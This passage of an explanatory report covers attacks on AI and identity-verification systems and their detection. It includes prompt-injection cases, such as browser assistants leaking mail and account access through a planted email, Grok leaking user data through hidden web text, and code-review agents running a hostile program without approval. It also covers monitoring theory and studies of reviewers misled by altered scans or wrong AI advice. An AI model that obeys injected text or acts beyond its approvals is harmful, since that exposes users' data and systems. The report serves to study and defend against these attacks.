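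Products have improved since then, though unevenly. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness detection products against fakes presented to a camera. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only four met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks. One product accepted no fakes but turned away 6% of genuine users. Another accepted 1.7% of fakes and turned away fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, so a product can stop nearly all fakes while rejecting few genuine users.

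Checks on identity documents did worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven the department tested accepted too many fraudulent documents. One of them rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

A good score against masks or screens held up to the camera is weak evidence that a system can detect injected video, which never passes through the camera. It is uncertain how easily criminals can inject such video. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) reviewed 17 face-swapping tools and found only three that could both swap faces live and feed the result into a verification session. It also reviewed eight tools for injecting video and judged most of them unreliable against modern checks that use unpredictable prompts and inspect the phone's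 software. However, a fraudster needs only one working tool, and the review of face-swapping tools relied on their makers' claims, without testing them.

### Agents and browser assistants

A browser assistant can read mail, open files and act in its user's name, so every account the user connects adds to what an attacker can gain. Notebookcheck describes tests from August 2026 by the security company Zenity on assistants including Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The attacker sent one prepared email. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, the attacker obtained the contents of the mailbox, access to the user's entire Google Drive, and control of the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even when the assistant was set to ask before acting.

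Companies also sell agents that check other people's software for hidden dangers, which requires reading hostile material. In July 2026 two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, planted text in a package of code and asked agents to review it. The agents, which were in autonomous mode, ran a hostile program on the user's machine without asking for approval. A user who had kept approvals switched on would have had a chance to stop them. openmatter, in *Industry Updates*, reports that the same text worked on products from two companies and on four models.

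Some agent failures come from flaws in the software around the model. The security company Manifold Security found that another browser extension could start any of nine built-in tasks in Claude's extension, including tasks that read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Training the model to resist injected text would not have helped. According to The Hacker News (2026), the user must already have installed another extension that can run on Claude's website, and an approval box appears by default. Users who have switched on "Act without asking" get no such warning (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

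Few of these reports include a success rate, but Adversa AI, another security company, counted its attempts to make Grok, xAI's chatbot, leak data. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise a web page containing hidden text. According to Malwarebytes, Grok then gave away the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. Cyber Security News reports that roughly 40% of about 20 attempts succeeded. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie between 20% and 60%. The failed attempts were due to Grok's errors in processing the hidden text, not to any safeguard, so a more capable model might have leaked data more often. Nobody had reported criminal use of the flaw.

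Most of these testers sell security products, and they choose which findings to publish, so their successes can't show what share of products would fail. But the problem extends well beyond one company. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists flaws in ten products and tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, that a single researcher published in the first half of August 2025.

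### Do attackers have the access that researchers assume?

Many academic attacks use gradients, which an attacker can calculate exactly only with a copy of the model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, argued that criminals seldom have or need such access. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also carried out the study of a commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe. Most of the pages that left the detector unsure were simply unlike its training data. The researchers examined a small group of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

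An attacker may also learn little from probing a real product. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, in which several layers combine machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block attacks that need many attempts. The final decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message made the difference. A laboratory classifier, by contrast, answers every query immediately and often gives a score.

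Researchers commonly measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's own work. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 but submitted first, so a criminal in a hurry might well prefer its method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

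*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders can't normally query such software, and the rules that network traffic must follow limit how far an attacker can alter it. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are therefore more practical for attackers, and resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks may not be worthwhile.

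This offers only limited reassurance about crafted inputs, for two reasons. First, an incident database omits attacks that nobody noticed, and an invisible change to an image is unusually easy to miss. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Second, an attacker can practise on a substitute, as Wang and colleagues did with the two patterns that hid a stop sign in every run. This method is unreliable, as the 28 failures show, but an attacker who owns the same model of car could privately test which pattern works.

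Simpler methods are also dangerous. The masks and wigs used against ID.me required no mathematics. PromptRiskDB records that in October 2024 security researchers found a ready-made tool on sale to criminals that produces false identity documents and matching selfie videos. In interviews with people who build machine-learning systems, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of partly automated fraud against systems in use. The dispute over access therefore mainly affects which defences to buy first. It has little bearing on agents that read outside material, because anyone can send an email or publish a web page.

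### From private report to repair

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker privately and wait before publishing. Until the maker repairs the product, anyone else who finds the same flaw can use it.

| Flaw, by its effect | Private report | Maker's response | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok leaks chats and personal details | 3 June 2026 | xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a repair | Open on 20 August, 78 days later |
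| Other extensions can start tasks in Claude for Chrome | May 2026 | Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed it as resolved | Open in the version released on 7 July |
| Other extensions can give Claude for Chrome instructions of their own | By May 2026 | Anthropic issued a partial repair | Still exploitable when the finders published |

Accounts of the Grok case differ slightly on whether xAI responded. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* says that Adversa had received no response, while Cyber Security News reports that xAI acknowledged the first message and ignored reminders on 4 and 10 August. The researchers reproduced the leak on 19 August. The next day, the OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) still listed the vulnerability as unpatched.

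A flaw can remain in a product after the report about it is closed. The second and third flaws in the table are related. Anthropic's repair limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks, but LayerX, the security company that found the broader flaw, says the root cause remained. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the repair restricted what extensions could request without changing which extensions could make requests. Manifold then found the remaining gap, and TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that the faulty code did not change in eight updates.

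Makers also disagree with researchers about what needs repair. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an earlier leak of users' messages, from 2024. The original attack stopped working after a few weeks. Three volunteers reproduced a workaround on the first try, but xAI closed the report of it, saying that the flaw had no practical impact. In July 2026, LayerX showed that six AI browsers could hand over users' passwords. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI repaired its browser, Anthropic's repair reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act and three smaller companies did not reply.

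These cases don't establish a typical repair time. The 78 days for Grok is a minimum, because the flaw was still open at the last check. The sample also overrepresents slow repairs, because researchers have more reason to go public when a maker ignores them, and an unrepaired flaw makes a better news story than one repaired within a week.

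## Theory: why harm grows before an attack is noticed

The damage from a flaw that stays open for 78 days depends on how often attackers use it and how much each use costs. If an attack runs at a steady pace, the total harm is

successful attacks per day × harm per success × (days to detection + days to containment).

Suppose a fraud ring has found a kind of doctored payslip that the benefit office's models accept. The office approves 12 false claims a day and pays $2,000 on each, so it loses $24,000 a day. The office doesn't know in advance how long detection will take, but it can estimate this from how staff check approvals.

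### Random checks

Staff check a random 1% of approvals and recognise a false claim 30% of the time when they see one. (The 30% is an assumption; researchers have measured real rates in experiments on reviewers.) Each false claim therefore has a 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 chance of exposing the ring. An event with probability p at each attempt takes 1/p attempts on average, so the office approves about 333 false claims, including the first one it catches. These claims cost the office $667,000 over 28 days.

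The attacker's speed makes no difference to this expected loss. At six claims a day the ring would last 56 days instead of 28, but the office would still pay about 333 claims. In general, the expected loss before detection is

h / (c × s),

where h is the harm per success, c the share of approvals checked and s the share of false claims that staff recognise. The number of attacks per day cancels out. Dwell time on its own is thus a poor guide to how much an attack cost.

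The ring's speed matters again once somebody has noticed the attack. If the office takes 14 days to block the payslips, the ring collects another $336,000 in that time, and a ring working twice as fast would collect $672,000.

| Approvals checked | False claims approved up to the first catch | Days to detection | Loss before detection | Loss including a 14-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 333 | 28 | $667,000 | $1,003,000 |
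| 5% | 67 | 5.6 | $133,000 | $469,000 |
| 10% | 33 | 2.8 | $67,000 | $403,000 |

Checking 5% of approvals instead of 1% saves more than half a million dollars. At 5%, most of the remaining cost comes from the slow response, and checking 10% instead saves slightly less than responding three days sooner would.

These are averages, and actual results vary widely by chance. If staff check 1% of claims, they have an even chance of catching the ring within 231 claims and a one-in-ten chance of needing more than 766. By that point, the office has paid out $1.5 million over 64 days.

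The calculation also assumes that each check is an independent chance to spot the fraud. This is doubtful if all the payslips come from one template, because a clerk who accepts one will probably accept the next. In the extreme case, the 30% would mean that staff always recognise three kinds of forgery in ten and never the other seven. Random checks would then catch a recognisable kind after about 100 claims, or $200,000, but would never catch the others.

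Finally, a clerk who catches a false claim has to realise that it is part of an attack. If the office treats the first two catches as isolated cases and recognises the attack only at the third, the expected loss before detection triples to $2 million.

### Monitoring with the cumulative-sum test

An office can also look for an attack without recognising any single false claim, by watching a figure such as the number of approvals per day. An alarm that goes off when one day's figure is far above normal will catch a sudden jump, but it can miss a small, lasting rise in which no single day looks unusual.

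The statistician E. S. Page published a better method for small rises in 1954. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets out the steps of his cumulative-sum test. Each day, the office works out how far the figure lies above its normal mean, measured in standard deviations (z), subtracts a fixed allowance (k) and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

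today's total = max(0, yesterday's total + z − k).

The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. The allowance normally brings the total back towards zero, but a lasting rise larger than the allowance makes the total grow day after day. The best allowance is half the rise the office wants to detect.

Bourazas illustrates this with ten samples at a normal level followed by ten at a slightly raised one. None of the samples crosses the usual limit of three standard deviations, but the running total passes its threshold at the third sample after the change. Detection was slightly faster by chance, because the total had already begun to climb before the change.

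A lower threshold catches attacks sooner and causes more false alarms. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that simple rules come close to the best possible trade-off when false alarms are rare. His result gives an approximate delay:

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / information per observation.

The information per observation measures how well, on average, one day's figure distinguishes an attack from normal business. If the daily figures follow a bell curve and the attack raises their mean by d standard deviations, the information is d²/2.

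Suppose the office accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days. Detection time is roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is 6.9, divided by the information gained each day. A rise of one standard deviation gives 0.5 units of information a day, so detection takes about 14 days. A rise half that size gives 0.125 units a day, so detection takes about 55 days. The smaller attack does half as much harm per day but lasts four times as long, so it does twice as much harm in total.

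Lorden's formula becomes exact only as false alarms become extremely rare. A more accurate approximation, which Bourazas also gives, puts the delay at about 10 days for the larger rise and 31 days for the smaller one, or 39 days if the office leaves the test tuned to the larger rise. With these delays, the smaller attack does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much harm as the larger one, so the rough formula overstates the difference but is right that the smaller attack does more harm.

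JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes detection delays for a common setting of the test, which gives a false alarm about every 465 observations. The test takes about 10 observations to find a rise of one standard deviation, 38 for half a standard deviation and 139 for a quarter. A method that judges each observation separately takes 44, 155 and 281 for the same rises, even though it gives false alarms somewhat more often.

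### What to watch

The choice of which figure to monitor can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose the office normally approves 1,200 claims a day. Random variation would give that number a standard deviation of about 35, so 12 extra claims would raise it by only a third of a standard deviation. Even a test tuned to that rise would need about 53 days to detect it, nearly twice as long as checking 1% of approvals at random.

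Now suppose that all the ring's payslips name newly registered employers, and that honest claims of this kind average 36 a day with a standard deviation of 6. The same 12 claims then raise the daily count by two standard deviations, and the test detects the rise in three or four days. But the office has to choose which count to watch before it knows what the ring is doing, and watching many counts at once produces more false alarms.

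The calculation assumes that the office knows the normal level, that the level is stable, that each day's figure is independent of the last, and that the attack starts at full strength and stays there. Benefit claims break several of these assumptions because they rise after a factory closes and stay high for weeks. In an example from Bourazas, a test meant to produce a false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 when the correlation between consecutive observations is 0.5. The usual remedy is to forecast each day's figure and apply the test to the forecasting errors.

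Lorden's formula also treats the size of the change as fixed. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that the formula no longer holds when an attacker knows the defender's limit on false alarms and adapts to it.

Real monitors can fall far short of the theoretical best even when nobody is attacking. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied Lorden's result to language models that begin to make things up partway through an answer. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the lowest possible average delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and it took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the shortfall arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information in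 the data.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The most direct sign of trouble would be a rise in the share of approvals that turn out to be false, but the office can't calculate that share until it learns the true outcomes. If it relied on tax records that arrive six months later, it would pay the ring $4.3 million before the first records arrived.

Card payments show such delays even where fraud is closely monitored. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time between the first fraud on a card and the moment the card was blocked. About 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. A first check has about a tenth of a second to accept or refuse a payment, and it lets many doubtful payments through to avoid refusing genuine ones. Slower models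 then raise alerts for human investigators, who are in short supply.

Meanwhile, more than 90% of the cards had at least one further transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 66% had at least four, though some of these may have been the owner's own purchases. Nguyen and colleagues found that the later transactions helped a model detect fraud. They measured delays only for frauds that somebody eventually confirmed, so their figures leave out any that the cardholder never noticed.

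Until the outcomes arrive, an attack may leave no trace in the statistics. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that before then, a change in which transactions are fraudulent can be detected only if the transactions themselves also look different. Payslips that resemble ordinary ones would not change the statistics. Card companies set a deadline for disputing a payment, which limits how late a dispute can arrive, but the benefit office has no such deadline for a citizen who doesn't know that somebody has claimed in her name.

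Late outcomes distort error statistics less than missing ones. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an error rate calculated from late outcomes is out of date but not biased if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the true answer. It becomes biased if either affects which outcomes become known. At the office, wrong refusals tend to come to light because refused claimants can appeal, but a fraudster whose claim succeeds won't complain. The known errors would then be mostly wrong refusals, and the office might respond by making the model more lenient.

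In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that no amount of past evidence can guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate can change. The proof compares two scenarios with identical records up to now. Every approval whose outcome is still unknown is honest in one scenario and fraudulent in the other. A rule that uses only the records must make the same decision in both scenarios, so it can't be safe in both.

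Deng proposes checking a random sample of decisions and allowing automatic approval only while the estimated fraud rate, plus an allowance for the age of the evidence, stays under a limit. In one example from a public collection of online payments, 85 of 6,643 checked approvals were fraudulent, and the evidence was 15 days old on average. The cautious estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit, so the method permitted automatic approval, assuming the rate had not changed over the 15 days. If the rate could have risen by 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been about 2.06%, and the method would not have permitted automatic approval.

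An attack can raise the fraud rate overnight, and an allowance based on ordinary history doesn't account for such a sudden change. Deng also found the histories in these datasets too sparse to set a useful allowance.

The checks also take up staff time. In a simulation with the same payments and a three-day delay, randomly checking 5% of payments left staff reviewing 27.0% of all payments, because the method had too little evidence to automate more. Checking 10% reduced the total to 23.2%. Checking 30% raised it to 37.6%, because most of the reviews were now random checks.

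### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose the office buys a detector that inspects every claim and flags 90% of false claims and only 2% of honest ones. On a day with 1,200 honest claims and 12 false ones, it flags about 11 false claims and 24 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its alerts are correct. If the ring sends only one false claim a day, fewer than 4% of the alerts are correct.

The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, gives the share of alerts that are correct as

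(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of claims that are false, d the share of false claims the detector flags and f the share of honest claims it flags. When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. With one false claim a day, the office would have to bring f down from 2% to 0.075% before half the alerts were correct. Raising d from 90% to 100% would barely help.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for intruders, and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in its performance. In a later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that the necessary false-alarm rate may sometimes be too low to achieve. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma,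 which is that investigating every alert is expensive but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times to address this.

Base rates are less of an obstacle when alerts can be combined. A single flagged claim is weak evidence, but the ring's 12 claims raise daily alerts from 24 to about 35, and the cumulative-sum test can detect that increase within days. This helps only if somebody keeps count of the alerts instead of closing them one at a time.

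### Why crafted inputs are hard to detect

A detector that rejected every crafted input on arrival would cut the dwell time to zero. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting such inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though noticing that something is wrong with a picture seems easier than working out what it really shows.

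A classifier that may refuse to answer is robust to changes up to size e if it labels the original picture correctly and, for any altered copy within distance e, either gives the right label or refuses. If such a classifier labels a copy altered by at most e/2, the label is right. If it refuses, we can search all pictures within e/2 of the altered copy for one that it accepts. The search must succeed because the original is among them. Any picture the search finds is within e/2 + e/2 = e of the original, so the classifier's label for it is also right.

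The combined procedure therefore labels every picture correctly after changes of up to e/2, without refusing any. This means that a reliable detector for changes of size e can be turned into a reliable classifier for changes half as large. Tramèr also proved the converse.

Reliable classifiers of this kind have proved very hard to build, which casts doubt on many claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. For example, one detector's developers reported 75% accuracy on small photographs under changes up to a certain size. Their result implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes half as large, but the best known classifier reached only 30% under those changes. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks, not against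 attacks designed to evade the detector itself.

The theorem does not rule out good detectors. The search in the proof is far too slow to run in practice, so detection could still be easier when computing power is limited. Tramèr doubts this because a lack of data seems to limit classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, but that judgement comes from experience, not from the proof. The proof also applies only to measures of distance that obey ordinary geometry, which excludes the usual measure for a sticker placed on an object.

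The theorem also covers only detectors that judge each input by itself. It leaves out the extra information a clerk uses when comparing a payslip with the employer's tax filings or noticing the same payslip in forty claims.

### Many copies of one model

If fifty benefit offices use the same model, the payslip that works in one will probably work in all of them. Suppose the ring attacks all fifty at once, with 12 successful claims a day in each. If the offices don't share information, each loses $667,000 on average before it detects the fraud, and together they lose $33 million.

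If the offices share every discovery immediately, the first one to detect the attack warns all the others. The expected loss before detection is then $667,000 for the whole group, the same as for a single office, and the group reaches it in little more than half a day. Nearly all the harm now occurs during the 14-day response, when losses of $1.2 million a day add up to $16.8 million. Organisations that share a model therefore gain a great deal from sharing reports of attacks, but only if somebody can also repair or switch off every copy quickly.

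Copies are also poor checks on each other. An office might have a second model review the first one's approvals, but if both come from the same foundation model, the second may accept the same payslips. How often it catches ordinary mistakes would then be a poor guide to how often it catches this attack.

### When errors return as training data

By the time staff catch one of the ring's claims, the supplier's retraining archive holds about 332 others marked as valid. If the response takes 14 days, another 168 join them. Standard training methods assume that such records are correct. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains why this assumption fails in card fraud. Investigators can check only a few alerts and many customers rarely read their statements, so fraud that nobody reports counts as genuine spending.

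A model that learns from these records may approve still more of the ring's claims. For illustration, if the supplier retrained the model every month and each round raised the ring's successes by 20%, the ring would go from 12 false claims a day to 30 by the sixth month. Over six months the office would pay it $7.1 million, compared with $4.3 million at a constant rate. Random checks would still catch the ring after 333 claims on average, however fast the claims came, as long as staff didn't learn to trust them too. The growth is most dangerous to an office that waits for tax records.

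Retraining can also weaken the monitoring. If the office recalculates its normal daily figures from recent months, those figures will include the ring's claims, and the running total will stop climbing.

Blocking the ring also does not undo what the model has learned. The harm sum assumes that successful attacks stop at containment, but a model trained on several hundred false approvals may go on accepting similar claims from other people. To be safe, the office would have to find and correct the ring's other claims in the archive before the next retraining, and no clerk has ever looked at most of them.

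## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

The loss estimate for the benefit office assumed that staff recognise 30% of the false claims they check. Researchers who study attacks on AI have rarely measured such rates. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) screened 9,275 papers on adversarial AI from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. They narrowed the list with keywords and an automatic comparison of abstracts, so they may have missed some. Most of the evidence on people who check AI decisions therefore comes from medicine and psychology, where experimenters usually plant wrong answers instead of attacking a model.

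### Altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues carried out an early direct test in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer. They trained one model to detect cancer and used generative models to add signs of cancer to images of healthy breasts or remove them from images of diseased ones.

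The diagnostic model classified 363 of 438 test images correctly, but it was not a strong model, finding only 44 of the 74 cancers. When the team altered the 363 correctly classified images, the model got 251 of them wrong (69.1%). Removing a cancer from the image caused an error in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one did so in 209 of 319.

These alterations change what a doctor sees, unlike the invisible changes that fool image classifiers. If an attacker has erased the tumour from the image, even a careful doctor will reach the wrong answer unless they realise the image is fake.

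Five breast radiologists tried to spot the fakes over five sessions. They first looked at 100 mammograms they knew were genuine, to get used to the reduced resolution. In the second session they saw another 100 genuine images, but the researchers did not tell them so. Three of the five radiologists failed to accept at least 40% of these as real. In the third session, half of the 436 images were altered. In the fourth, a training session, they saw 100 originals beside their altered copies and a picture of the difference, without further explanation. The fifth session repeated the test with 440 new images.

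| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted before training | After | Genuine images recognised before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the five radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Training helped two of them and made the least experienced one worse. Their average accuracy across all images was 64% both before and after training, though Zhou and colleagues call the training promising. The radiologist with 13 years' experience caught more fakes after training, mainly by calling more images fake.

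False alarms would be a serious problem in a hospital. Before training, the best reader wrongly rejected 6% of genuine images as fake. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, that reader would raise about 84 false alarms for every fake caught.

The radiologists in this study were looking for fakes and did not have to make a diagnosis. They also had no patient histories, which might have exposed some of the fakes. The results show how well specialists detect tampering when it is their only task, but in a clinic they always have other work to do.

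### Radiologists who did not expect fakes

*CT-GAN* (2019) reports a smaller experiment that came closer to clinical work. Three radiologists diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They found cancer in 29, 30 and 30 of the 30 scans with planted tumours, and missed it in 28, 27 and 26 of the 30 scans from which the researchers had removed every tumour. They made one mistake between them on the 20 untouched scans. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise near one of the removed tumours.

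The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Planting tumours now deceived them 70% of the time, down from 99.2%, but removing tumours still deceived them 90% of the time, down from 95.8%. The radiologists also mistook some real tumours for fakes and had little confidence in their answers. In a hospital, they might well have kept such doubts to themselves.

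A radiologist searching for tumours has little attention left for signs of tampering. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not see it.

Expertise does protect against crude forgeries. *CT-GAN* also tested ten scans with tumours simply pasted in. One of the radiologists, who had been warned, identified all ten as fake but also mistook three of the ten genuine scans for fakes.

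Forgers have since gained much better tools. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2026) describes a test of 17 radiologists on X-rays, half of them generated by AI. The researchers first asked them to rate the technical quality of images made with ChatGPT, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that seven of the 17 realised AI had made some of the images. Once warned about the fakes, the radiologists told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92% and did not depend on years of experience.

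Those images were entirely artificial. An attacker who wants to change one patient's diagnosis would more likely start from a real scan, and such fakes are harder to spot. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists identified 56.1% of the fakes that a model had made from a written description, but only 34.0% of those it had made from a real X-ray of a healthy person. They also mistook 7.6% of genuine images for fakes.

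With some kinds of scan, specialists do no better than chance at telling synthetic images from real ones. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, four readers of bone scans were right 47.7% of the time. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labelled 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real ones as synthetic.

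### Automation bias

In many attacks the evidence is sound and only the model's answer is wrong, so the reviewer has what they need to correct it but may trust the model instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system fails to flag. At the benefit office, a clerk might notice an odd payslip and approve the claim anyway because the model scored it as safe. Another clerk might never look at the payslip because nothing drew attention to it. An attacker who wants a false claim to pass as routine depends mostly on reviewers overlooking problems, but most of the recent trials measure whether people act on wrong advice.

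*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

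*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from Pakistan, found that doctors trained to use AI were still misled by its errors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six written cases and was free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

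References can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer from an AI model. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer and its sources. With the model's help, overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

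The numbers are small, and cause and effect may partly run the other way, since a doctor who is already half persuaded will more readily see support in a source. The result is still worrying for systems that look up reference documents, because someone who poisoned those documents could supply both a wrong answer and an apparent source for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if fixing it took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. An office could unintentionally discourage corrections in the same way by letting clerks approve a claim with one click but requiring a written reason to stop it.

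### Persuasive explanations

Developers often add explanations so that people can judge an AI system's answers. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested what happens when an attacker controls the explanation. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

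In about 65% of ratings, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation. In those ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants distinguished wrong answers from correct ones much better when they relied on their own knowledge, with average trust of 4.47 and 5.76 respectively, but they relied on it for only a fifth of the wrong answers. Trust in wrong answers was higher on medium and hard questions than on easy ones, so the explanations were most persuasive when participants were least able to check them. The most persuasive explanations resembled ordinary expert writing.

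The experiment shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that an answer is right, which matters to a clerk who sees only the model's summary of a claim. It doesn't show how many people would have made a wrong decision, because the average was a moderate 4.5 on a seven-point scale and nobody had to act on an answer or face the consequences.

### Experts at their own work

Some researchers have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares nine studies that found it with four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine tested experts on tasks from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested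 experts on such tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no reason to check the AI carefully.

Pathologists in two recent experiments resisted wrong AI advice fairly well. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The advice also corrected 29 wrong estimates, so on this measure it did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct estimates more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

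Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists and the Pakistani doctors were also experts working on familiar material. The kind of error may also matter. Any pathologist would immediately reject some of a model's ordinary mistakes, but experimenters plant believable errors, as an attacker would. The reassuring results are therefore probably better evidence about ordinary errors than about attacks.

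### Why people miss rare things

In most of the reader studies of fake scans, at least half the images were fake. In real use nearly all would be genuine, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

If only one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, a screener who clears every bag will be right 99% of the time. When weapons are this rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one, and they decide sooner that a bag is clear. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look directly at fewer of the objects in each bag. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more weapons.

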